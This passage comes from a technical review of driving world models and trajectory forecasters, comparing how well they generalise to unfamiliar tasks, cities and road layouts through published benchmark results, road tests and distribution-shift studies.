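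### When the situation is unfamiliar

A network that could learn to map observations directly to actions may still not learn to do so well enough to handle new situations. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) tested this in *iWAM* by retraining the Fast-WAM design on a large, varied collection of robot recordings and giving it tasks in settings it had not seen. It succeeded in 13.3% of 60 trials across three tasks with a real robot, while a version that generated the future before choosing an action succeeded in 80.0%. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM design placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three.

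On familiar tasks from a standard benchmark, the same two designs were about one point apart, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results. The gap on unfamiliar tasks varied a lot. It was only three to seven points when the researchers altered the benchmark's objects, positions and instructions, and the real-robot result may partly reflect how well this one training set suited each design. Kapoor and colleagues compare the effect to the way language models often handle new problems better when they work through intermediate steps.

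They also found a way to get most of the benefit with less computation. In a flow-matching model, each starting pattern of noise leads to one future. They trained the network to go from noise to future in a single step, and gave the action network the features from that step without producing the video. In training, they worked backwards from each recorded future to its noise, so that the features matched the movements the robot had to learn. This version succeeded in 85% of the real-robot trials and was about six times faster than generating the future.

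Neither SimWAM nor SV-WAM repeated its comparison on unfamiliar roads. The nearest evidence is SimWAM's result on nuScenes, which it had not trained on. Its average distance error was 0.96 metres, the same as that of DriveWAM, a planner that uses the same video generator and does imagine the future at run time. But the two systems differ in other ways, and nuScenes was recorded entirely in Boston and Singapore, which are also among the cities in NAVSIM's driving logs. Both models were therefore probably tested in familiar cities, although the cameras were new to them.

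### From the benchmark to Shanghai

Removing video generation does not by itself make these planners fast enough. SimWAM takes 518 milliseconds on an A100, and SV-WAM takes 342 on an H20, another data-centre card. Wang, Li and colleagues measured four rival planners on the H20 at between 515 and 1,383 milliseconds. Timings from different papers are hard to compare. One of the rivals, Epona, took 1.15 seconds in this test, but Jia and colleagues list it at 0.4 frames per second, or 2.5 seconds per frame, on the same type of card.

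A successor to Epona has driven on public roads. *EponaX* (Horizon Robotics World Model Team, 2026) describes a model trained on about 35,000 hours of driving. During training, it predicted the appearance, depth and contents of the scene up to 20 seconds ahead. The team then removed the parts of the model that made those predictions, leaving 2.4 billion of its 3.1 billion parameters to run in the car. The car updated its plan ten times a second using two copies of the model on two powerful desktop graphics cards. If the copies took turns, each plan could have taken up to 200 milliseconds, so we can't infer from the update rate how old the information behind a plan was.

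The car drove about 240 kilometres on four routes in Shanghai, by day and night and in rain. The safety drivers intervened 64 times, or once every 3.7 kilometres. The paper's headline figure is three to five safety-related interventions per 100 kilometres, which counts only 12 of the 64. It excludes interventions for breaking rules, including 24 at traffic lights. Some of those may have been slow starts on green, but the paper doesn't separate them from failures to stop on red. Counting all 24 as safety-related would raise the rate to about 15 per 100 kilometres. One route had 10.3 safety-related interventions per 100 kilometres even by the narrower count.

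The Horizon Robotics team also drove altered versions of the model for one lap each of a 20-kilometre route and compared the results with NAVSIM.

| What the team changed | PDMS | Interventions in one lap |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model the car's current action as an input | 90.7 | 63 |
| Left that input out | 90.2 | 8 |
| Let the planner read only the last layer of the main network | 90.2 | 76 |
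| Let the planner read all 28 layers | 90.3 | 9 |
| In training, predicted 1 second ahead | not reported | 23 |
| In training, predicted 1 to 10 seconds ahead | not reported | 9 |
| In training, predicted 1 to 20 seconds ahead | not reported | 5 |

The last three rows support using prediction as a training signal. The model drove better after learning to predict further ahead, although it made no such predictions on the road. Each row covers only one lap in changing traffic, so the difference between 9 and 5 could be chance, but the drop from 23 to 5 is harder to attribute to chance.

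The first four rows weaken the case against imagining at run time. Versions that scored within half a point on NAVSIM differed by a factor of eight on the road. The model that received its own current action tended to continue it even as the traffic changed, so it often failed to pull away or brake, yet NAVSIM scored it slightly higher. SimWAM scored nearly the same with and without imagining, but on the same benchmark, so there could still be a large difference in real driving. The Shanghai tests don't settle this, because the team did not drive a version that kept its prediction heads.

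### Practising inside the model

The remaining approach uses the world model as a training simulator. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the policy trains on rollouts generated by the world model and then drives as a reactive agent, acting on what it currently observes. The car runs only the policy while driving, so the world model doesn't need to be fast.

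comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, has released a policy trained this way. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, wanted to fix a weakness that driving policies share with traffic models: those that only copy recordings get little practice at recovering from their own small errors.

The world model has 500 million parameters and was trained on about 6,700 hours of video. A practice run starts with two seconds of real driving. The policy then steers, and the model generates what the cameras would record next. The model, but not the policy, also receives one second of the real recording from a few seconds later, so the simulated car has to end up where the human driver did. The model proposes a path back to that point, and the policy learns to follow it.

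Goff and colleagues compared this policy with one that only copied recordings and one trained in an older kind of simulator, which shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint using estimated depth.

| Result | Copied recordings only | Older simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Returned to its lane position | 5 of 24 tests | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
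| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 tests | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Share of driving time with the system on | not reported | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance with the system on | not reported | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy that best matched the recordings was the worst at driving, so open-loop accuracy was again misleading. Practice in simulation clearly helped, but in these tests the world model was no better for practice than the older simulator. Goff and colleagues expect the world model to become the better of the two with more data and computing power, because the older simulator's shifted images become unusable when the simulated car moves more than about four metres from its recorded position.

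The last two rows come from 500 users over about two months. The policy controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise-control system set the speed using radar and detection of the car in front. The driver had to supervise throughout. The figures measure how much people chose to use the system, which is some evidence that it was useful, but they don't measure crashes or corrections. Differences in routes or traffic could also explain a gap of a few percentage points.

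A policy can learn to exploit the flaws of its simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing agent did. Goff and colleagues guarded against this by adding noise that limits how much information the policy receives from the images. Their simulator has other flaws that matter less for steering. When they commanded a half-metre sideways move, the generated video showed a smaller one. In one example, a traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. A policy can learn to stay in its lane from such a model, but the model would be poorly suited to teaching it when an oncoming driver will give way.

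### Large models behind a smaller one

Waymo's published design runs prediction on the car and makes heavy use of large models off the car. Its December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which can interpret images in words, helps with unusual scenes that need more reasoning. A "world decoder" turns the output of both into forecasts, a map and proposed paths.

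From this base, Waymo builds large teacher models for three jobs: driving, simulating traffic and criticising the driving. It then trains smaller student models to imitate them, a process called distillation. In the standard form, if the teacher gives probability $p_k$ to outcome $k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, training reduces

$$\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

A recording of the left turn shows only that the oncoming car kept going. A teacher model might assign a 30% chance to that car slowing down, so the student can learn about an outcome that didn't happen in the recording. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Waymo does not say whether it uses this exact loss.

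The student in the car still outputs explicit objects and road elements. The separate layer that checks each proposed path can use these to test whether the path crosses a cyclist's predicted position. But if that layer relied only on the same list of objects as the planner, it would approve a path through a cyclist that perception had missed.

Waymo's post doesn't give the size of the models, how long they take to run in the car or how much accuracy is lost in distillation. It doesn't report how often the checking layer rejects a path, or what the car does then. It also doesn't specify whether the car predicts a separate future for each path it considers, or predicts the traffic once and tests every path against that forecast.

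## Why might predicting whole scenes generalise better, and does it?

Many developers expect driving world models to cope better than trajectory forecasters with places, vehicles and customs that were missing from their training data. The argument has four premises:

1. Raw sensor recordings need few human labels, so developers can use far more of them. *INTERACT* (2026) applies this idea by pretraining a driving system on unlabelled video.
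2. A model that has to predict everything in a scene learns regularities of motion that it can reuse elsewhere. Hou and colleagues make this case for robots in general, including cars.
3. Broad video, such as footage from the internet, shows situations that no company's test cars have recorded. Waymo makes this argument for its simulator, the Waymo World Model.
4. Performance improves predictably as developers add data and computing power. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, provide the main evidence, from Waymo's driving data.

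Even if all four premises are true, world models may not transfer better than trajectory forecasters, because forecasters may share the same advantages. No published study appears to have compared the two in an unseen city with the same data and planner. But there is evidence on each premise, and some of it favours world models.

### Do world models get more data?

Trajectory forecasters also need few new labels, although people had to label data to train the software that tracks the agents. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of tracked driving, far more than the 14,000 hours used for the video model GAIA-2 or the roughly 35,000 for EponaX.

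Learning from video also takes a lot of computing. Waymo's model describes the next 11 seconds for eight agents with 176 tokens, while GAIA-2 has to produce about 400,000 numbers for one second of footage from five cameras. Training without labels removes one limit on the amount of data, but the computing required still limits it.

A better reason to use raw recordings is that they contain what a tracker leaves out. This could matter most in a new country, where the tracker may miss kinds of vehicle it wasn't trained to detect.

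### What Waymo's scaling study measured

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models similar to MotionLM, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. Human safety drivers had recorded the data over 5.6 million miles in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each model received five seconds of tracks, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and learned to predict how eight agents would move.

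On held-out recordings, the loss of the best model for each computing budget closely followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computing used in training, and $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as $C$ grows. The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much computing Waymo used. Some of it may reflect how unpredictable drivers are. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that limited data, overlaps between training examples, and the small set of features that perception passes on contribute to it. If they are right about the features, a model that works from raw sensor data could reach a lower loss, but they did not test one.

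The best number of parameters grew in proportion to $C^{0.63}$, where $C$ is the computing power used for training, and the best number of training examples grew in proportion to $C^{0.44}$. Ten times the computing power therefore calls for about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. With the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which suits a car because it has little time to run a large model.

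Failures in closed-loop simulation fell too. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver.

In another experiment, the models learned only from other road users' movements and then had to predict the Waymo car's path. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recordings that included the car's own path. This is encouraging because every drive records many other drivers without extra effort. But Waymo's sensors recorded all of this data, so the result may not hold for footage from other vehicles.

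The study is good evidence that scale helps, but it gives no reason to prefer world models that predict the whole scene. Baniodeh and colleagues call joint forecasting "a simple form of world modeling", but all 84 of their models can predict only what the perception system has tracked.

Lower loss on similar recordings also doesn't mean that a model will predict well somewhere new. Suppose two models trained in the United States predict which side of an empty road a car will join. One gives the right-hand side a probability of 90%, and the other 99%. In the United States, where the car joins the right, their losses are 0.11 and 0.01, so the second model is better. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, their losses are 2.3 and 4.6. More American data would make the second model more confident, and so even worse in Singapore. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that learning from other drivers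 could help with new areas, but they leave that test to future work.

Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, raises a different objection in KrASIA. Recordings of human driving show how people react to other people, but not how they react to a self-driving car that behaves differently. Lou argues that developers have to observe those reactions on the road. Waymo's study used no autonomous miles, so its results can't be used to answer this objection.

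### Do video models learn the rules of motion?

Physics is a cleaner test of whether predicting whole scenes teaches reusable rules, because researchers know the right answer. Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) trained video models from scratch on simple scenes of moving balls. When a ball moved at constant speed, one model's average velocity error was 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the measurement limit of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

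The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. For example, a model trained on data that included mirror-image videos could make a slow ball suddenly reverse direction.

The models handled new combinations of familiar objects better than unfamiliar speeds. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, and tested the models on ten combinations left out of training. The share of physically implausible videos fell from 67% after training on six combinations to 10% after training on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Driving in a new city is more like this test than the one with unfamiliar speeds, because most of what a car meets there is a new arrangement of familiar things.

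Results from 2026 are mixed. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested whether three open video generators could produce scenes with a requested physical property, such as the strength of gravity. One of them, CogVideoX, was asked for a ball falling under gravity of 5 to 15 metres per second squared. The request had no detectable effect, and the gravity depended instead on the random seed, which sets the starting noise. The ball always accelerated at about 11.4 metres per second squared with one seed and about 7.1 with another.

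These were older models prompted with text, and many of their clips had no motion that the software could measure, so the test is weak evidence about a driving model trained on numerical actions. *Principia* (2026) shows similar failures, including pendulums that swing to the centre and hover there. However, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a video model's internal activations can distinguish plausible from implausible motion even when its output breaks the same physical laws. This matters for cars because several planners use a video model's activations without generating the video.

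*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for broad pretraining. The researchers simulated objects, such as a lamp, hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They adapted six pretrained video generators to predict the motion, using 5,206 videos and no physics equation in the loss. The objects' effective pendulum lengths ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training, and the tests added lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so the researchers could calculate the pendulum length implied by the motion in each predicted video.

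| | Wan, a pretrained video generator | Two models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Error on validation videos, compared with Wan's | 1 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| Tests in which the assumed length correctly went beyond the training range | 36 of 36 | 14 to 18 of 36 |
| Result with three hanging objects, when training showed only one | Kept all three | Merged them into one |

The models trained from scratch fitted the familiar cases better but transferred worse. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' result, since their models had no video pretraining either. Pretraining may not fully explain the difference, because Wan is also far larger than the two networks it beat.

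Wan extrapolated only to lengths 14% to 17% away from the nearest length in training. It also did poorly on sudden events. When a version of Wan predicted a block rocking on the floor, the block lost less than a third of the speed it should have at each impact.

Physical laws are also the easy part of driving in a new place, because they don't change. They are the same in Boston and Singapore, but drivers in the two cities keep to different sides of the road. A model that has learned mechanics may predict how a skidding lorry will move but fail to predict whether an oncoming driver will give way.

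### Does pretraining on video help a planner?

Predicting whole scenes generally does generalise better on the usual benchmarks. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) attached a simple planner to different pretrained networks. The planner scored 86.1 with V-JEPA 2, pretrained on video, and 76.1 with DINOv2, pretrained on still images. In *Uni-World VLA* (2026), pretraining raised the NAVSIM score, PDMS, from 82.1 to 88.2. *INTERACT* used the same planner and varied only the amount of driving video in pretraining. Every pretrained version beat a baseline that learned only from trajectories, and more video gave better results.

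The gains are smaller in systems that already perform well. *ReDrive* (2026) reports that training the planner to also predict future features raised its PDMS from 89.2 to 89.9.

General video seems less useful for pretraining than driving video. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) compared a network pretrained on driving video with several pretrained on general video. The driving network was better at anticipating collisions and at estimating the car's speed and position. It was also better at forecasting paths when the whole network was fine-tuned, but not when it was kept fixed.

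A large collection of ordinary driving data doesn't teach a model everything it needs either. *StressDream* (2026) reports that extra training on data that included recorded collisions was important for getting Vista, a driving video model, to generate plausible crashes.

*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) tests more directly whether a world model makes better use of extra data. It compares several planners trained on NAVSIM alone with the same planners trained first on nuPlan, a larger dataset, and then on NAVSIM.

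| Planner | PDMS, NAVSIM only | PDMS, nuPlan first |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 50 million parameters | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| TransFuser, 7 billion parameters | 77.9 | 71.6 |
| Large model with image tokens, no world modelling | 68.7 | 62.2 |
| The same model, with world modelling | 80.7 | 85.6 |
| Large model with continuous image features, no world modelling | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| The same model, with world modelling | 83.9 | 85.3 |

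The large planners improved with the extra data when they had a world model, but gained almost nothing or got worse without one. However, the small TransFuser, which has no world model, gained 4.4 points, about as much as the best gain with a world model. World modelling may therefore remedy a problem of large networks, which can memorise driving paths without learning much about the scene.

The paper presents these results as evidence of generalisation to new kinds of driving. They don't show transfer to new places, because NAVSIM uses nuPlan's recordings. None of the PDMS results above show it either, since NAVSIM's standard training and test scenes come from the same four cities.

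Robot experiments suggest that such tests may understate the benefit. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), removing the world model from a robot-arm system lowered its success rate by 1.35 percentage points on a standard set of tasks and by 7.21 points on a harder set with altered conditions. The iWAM robot experiments showed a similar pattern.

### From Boston to Singapore

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled test in unseen cities. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no training in the place where it is tested. They used the planner LAW, changed the network that encodes its camera images, and trained it in one city of the nuScenes dataset. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds.

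| Image encoder | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Trained on unlabelled driving images, wide format | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| The same method, square format | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

With the ordinary encoder, the error in Singapore was almost ten times the error in Boston. Pretraining on wide driving images nearly removed the gap, but with square images most of it remained. When the wide version was trained in Singapore, it did badly even when tested there. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

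The pretraining images came from nuScenes itself, and Naeinian and colleagues do not report leaving out Singapore, the test city. If they kept it in, the encoder had already been trained on images of the city's streets.

They also tested two other planners on NAVSIM. Pretraining on driving images raised the average score in unseen cities by about 3% to 4% for a camera-only planner, but the gains were smaller and less consistent when the planner also had lidar. With an ordinary encoder, the lidar planner averaged only 48.9 to 56.8 in unseen cities, depending on where it had trained. They made the abstract more cautious in June 2026, limiting the NAVSIM gains to "several" training cities.

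The study compares ways of learning from still images, so it doesn't test world-model pretraining. Every version of LAW in the table learns to predict future features, including the one whose error rose tenfold. Learning to predict the future in one city was therefore not enough to make a planner work in another.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), SparseDrive, a planner without a world model, was trained only in Boston. Its error was 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three parts of Singapore, a much smaller increase than LAW's with the ordinary encoder. However, *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of 0.54 metres for SparseDrive on the same transfer, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. RoCA cut that error to 0.49 metres using a Gaussian process, a statistical technique, rather than a world model.

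Knowledge of the local roads may matter more than the type of model. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving policies in simulation by having simulated cars drive among one another. Policies trained on a map of Singapore did far better there than policies trained only in Boston, although neither had any recordings of people driving in Singapore.

*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compares world models trained on different data by their prediction errors on scenes from Miami and Austin in the Argoverse 2 dataset. A model trained on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 together scored 0.228, where lower is better, while one trained on the same number from nuPlan alone scored 0.273. Even a model trained on 200,000 scenes from Argoverse 2 alone scored 0.264, so variety seems to have helped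 more than volume. However, the score measures errors in each model's own learned features, and Jaiswal did not test whether a car would drive better.

*InDRiVE* (2025) let a world model explore simulated streets before giving it a driving task. After a little practice at the task, the model succeeded 2 to 7 percentage points more often in an unseen town than DreamerV3, a world-model system trained from scratch on the same total amount of driving. Both systems used world models, so the result shows the value of exploring first.

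### What companies have demonstrated

Companies report much broader transfer than any controlled study has shown. According to an announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve has driven zero-shot in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. Wayve uses "zero-shot" to mean driving "without city-specific fine-tuning before deployment", so the training data may still have included those cities.

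According to Wayve slides by Simone Fabris, the company had no earlier data for 14% of the cities on its road trip, such as Varese in Italy, and only sparse data from partners for another 47%, such as Seattle. That leaves about two in five where Wayve already had more than sparse data. Driving in a city with no local data is still impressive, even with a safety driver, but the headline count of cities includes many easier cases.

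Wayve has also reported how quickly its system adapts to new countries. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the system's performance in the United States approached its performance in Britain after it trained on 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks. Training on British, American and German data together also worked better in each country than training on local data alone. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the system drove in Japan on the first day. Its performance there doubled within a month, at which point, according to EVMagz, Japanese data made up 1% of the training data.

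The reports leave the performance measure undefined. A doubling could mean going from 5 to 10 kilometres between interventions, or from 500 to 1,000.

There is even less published evidence for transfer between vehicles. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, says its software drove a new Volvo model on motorways and city streets without any new training data, but gives no intervention rate. *Metis* (2026) shows pictures from a zero-shot outdoor run by a system that had learned to generate video.

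Wayve (2025) credits its results to one model that learns from data gathered around the world. That may be right, but the same results could come from the variety of the data, the skill of the engineers or easy routes. None of these demonstrations includes a comparison with a system trained on the same drives without predicting whole scenes.

### A comparison that would settle it

A fair test would start with one set of drives and one planner. Researchers would pretrain one copy of the planner's camera network to forecast the paths of tracked agents and an identical copy to predict the whole scene, using the same recordings and the same amount of computing. A copy with no pretraining would show how much either task helps. A fourth copy, pretrained on general video as well as the drives, would separate the effect of the prediction task from that of extra data.

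The researchers would have to keep the test cities out of every stage of training, including pretraining. At least one test city should have traffic on the other side of the road, and one test should use a different camera arrangement. The benchmark in *CityGen* (2026) could be a starting point because it separates training and test data by city and covers planning. *DriveZero* (2026) describes closed-loop driving tests in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from four datasets.

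If one planner collided in 3% of scenes and another in 2%, the researchers would need to test each planner on about 3,800 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also repeat the training several times, since changing only the shape of the images changed Naeinian and colleagues' result by a factor of four.

They could then give each planner 0, 10 and 100 hours of local driving data and measure how much it needs to drive as well as it does where it was trained. If scene prediction produces better driving with no local data, the case for world models is strong. If its advantage disappears after ten hours, a company that can collect ten hours in every new city has little reason to pay for scene prediction.

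## How much do forecasts worsen when the road differs from the training data?

A forecaster can fail on an unfamiliar road for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Let $x$ be what the forecaster observes, such as recent tracks and the map, and $y$ be what a road user does next.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but people respond to each situation as before, so $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A forecaster trained at quiet suburban junctions has a similar problem in a crowded city centre, because its training data contains few examples of such scenes.

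In *label shift*, the frequency of each outcome, $p(y)$, changes, but the distribution of observations for each outcome, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. Suppose 20% of cars at a junction turn right in the training data. Of those, 80% slow down early, as do 20% of the cars that drive straight on. Half of the cars that slow down early therefore turn right. A diversion then raises the share of right turns to 60%. Drivers in each group slow down early as often as before, but now 86% of the cars that do so turn right, so a forecast of 50% is far too low. Engineers can correct this without retraining if they know the new frequencies.

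*Concept shift* changes $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 40 km/h. It will probably drive through if its road has priority and brake if it has to give way. More data collected under the old rule can't fix the forecast. The model needs either local examples or an input that identifies the rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, warns that concept shift between places can be tricky to spot. A detector that only checks whether the inputs look familiar will miss it, because the inputs haven't changed.

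A move to another country usually brings all three.

### One dataset, split three ways

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shift without collecting new data. They took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's motion dataset and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They split the scenarios at random in a control experiment and chose test scenarios unlike the rest in three others.

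- **Background agents.** Human annotators had marked which road users influenced the self-driving car. The researchers held out the scenarios with the most irrelevant road users, then deleted those road users from the test scenes. A good forecast of the car's path should not change.
- **Safety-relevant scenes.** They held out the scenarios with the highest danger scores from the car's point of view, adapting a method from *SafeShift* (2023).
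- **Road layouts.** They converted each map into a graph, grouped similar graphs, and held out the most distinctive groups. These turned out to be mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

The study trained four transformers (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced MTR) and a small naive network that receives only the target's own track, with no map and no other road users. The table gives the change in error from validation to test scenes, averaged over all five models except in the third column.

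| Split | minFDE | minFDE, naive model alone | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (no shift) | +0.6% | +1.2% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Background agents | +21.1% | +12.3% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| Safety-relevant scenes | +10.9% | +3.0% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Road layouts | +13.0% | −4.6% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

The background-agents split produced the largest rise in forecast error, but deleting road users can't explain all of it. The naive model never receives other road users as input, yet its error rose by 12%. The held-out scenes must therefore also be harder or differ in some other way. The four transformers' error rose by an average of 23%, so perhaps half of that rise comes from the deletion.

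On the same split, the forecasts got worse but the measured collision rate fell for every model except AutoBot, whose rate rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path. Even the naive model's rate fell by 12%. Deleting the background agents leaves fewer road users to hit, so a worse forecast can collide less often. The lower rate is therefore not evidence of safer forecasts.

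In the safety-relevant scenes the pattern was reversed, and the miss rate hardly changed while predicted collisions rose by a quarter. From the miss rate alone, a team would have concluded that its forecaster handled these scenes about as well as ordinary ones.

The road-layout split is the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity itself makes forecasts worse. The transformers learned from complicated junctions and were tested on simple roads. The naive model's error fell on these held-out roads, so they were probably no harder to forecast, but the transformers' error rose by an average of 17%, with increases ranging from 8% for MTR to 37% for AutoBot.

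### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores. For each error measure $m$, they divide a reference's error by the model's error, on familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and take the geometric mean. They then average over the five error measures:

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

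For *quality*, the reference is the naive model. For *stability*, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. Higher is better for both. Averaged over the three shifted splits, the scores are:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR (reduced) | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

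The naive model is the most stable because its accuracy was already low. AutoBot is the least stable. Its collision rate on safety-relevant scenes rose by 45%, but only to 3.2%, less than half of Wayformer's 6.6%. The final rate would matter more for planning than the percentage change.

A good stability score can also hide a decline. On the safety-relevant split, Wayformer's collision rate rose by 27% between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, yet its score was 1.03, which would suggest an improvement. Removing the dangerous scenes had made its validation set easier, and the geometric mean let the resulting gains cancel the losses. The separate errors are more informative than either score.

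Each model had only one training run per split, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. All the data comes from the United States, so the models couldn't be tested under other countries' traffic rules.

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) used the same dataset to test new combinations of familiar situations separately from new situations. It sorted road users into 11 groups by their own situation (such as speed and lane) and 11 groups by their social situation (such as a car crossing from the left). MTR's errors rose by an average of 5.0% on new combinations of familiar situations and 14.7% when at least one of the situations was new, although a simple physics model performed about equally well on the two test sets. Kang and colleagues' video models also performed better on new combinations than on new speeds.

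Changes to the network reduced these gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but Stoler and colleagues measured both against the original model's error on familiar scenes. The changed model also improved on familiar scenes, and relative to its own error there, the gaps are about 7% and 13%. The changes therefore improved forecasts overall without making them much less sensitive to unfamiliar situations.

### Predicting where a forecaster will work

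Before sending cars to a new place, a developer would like to know how well a forecaster will transfer. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a distance between datasets can predict this. They collected 24 datasets, from German motorways to pedestrians in Cyprus, trained a reduced version of the forecaster QCNet on each, and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 source-target pairs.

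To measure distance, they trained a separate network on all the datasets together. It compresses each road user's recent motion and surroundings into 32 numbers, from which it has to reconstruct the past and predict the future. They then summarised each dataset by the average and spread of those numbers, as if they followed a bell curve in 32 dimensions. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the test dataset $E$ to the training dataset $T$. In one dimension, with averages $\mu$ and spreads $\sigma$, it is

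$$D(E \,\|\, T) = \ln\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\sigma_E^2 + (\mu_E-\mu_T)^2}{2\sigma_T^2} - \frac12$$

The distance between two datasets depends on which one is used for training. Suppose two datasets have the same average, but one is three times as spread out. Training on the broad one and testing on the narrow one gives a distance of 0.65. The reverse gives 2.90, because the narrow dataset doesn't cover the broad one. In the study, the distance was 358 for training on Waymo's data and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse.

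Without fine-tuning, distance had a rank correlation of 0.81 with forecast error on the test dataset, compared with 0.62 for average speed alone. The 0.81 is somewhat inflated because Westny and colleagues chose some settings of the distance measure for their high correlation on these same pairs. The collection also mixes motorways with pedestrian squares, which are easy to tell apart, so distance may be less informative between two similar cities.

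A more practical test was to choose one training dataset for each target. Choosing the dataset nearest the target gave an average error 21% above that of the best source, and this dataset was among the three best sources for 83% of targets. Choosing the largest dataset instead gave an average error 243% above the best. This agrees with Jaiswal's finding that variety can matter more than volume.

The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. When models were pretrained on various sources and fine-tuned on Argoverse, sources closer to Argoverse generally gave better results, but the researchers give no correlation coefficient for this pattern. They do report a correlation of 0.73 between distance and forgetting, which is how much worse a model becomes on its original dataset after fine-tuning on another. This correlation is based on 20 pairs, with a plausible range of 0.40 to 0.91. So distance is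 useful for predicting where a forecaster will work without new training, but less useful for predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

### Stuttgart and Sunnyvale

*Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) compares German and American driving more directly. The Bosch-led team recorded traffic around Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California, converted it to the Argoverse 2 format, and trained QCNet on different parts of it. The table gives minFDE in metres.

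| Training data | Bosch test data | Argoverse 2 test data |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch only | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 1.37 | 0.60 |
| Argoverse 2, then Bosch | 0.70 | 0.82 |

On Bosch's data, the model trained only on Argoverse 2 had twice the error of the local model and a miss rate of 20%, compared with 7%. At a German roundabout, its predicted paths did not always stay on the road, since Argoverse 2 contains few roundabouts. Speeds also differ, with the fastest vehicles reaching about 150 km/h in Bosch's data and 70 km/h in Argoverse 2. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gap but caused some forgetting, raising the error on Argoverse 2 from 0.60 to 0.82 metres.

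Splitting Bosch's own data by city removes differences in equipment and map format.

| Training data | Stuttgart test data | Sunnyvale test data |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.58 |

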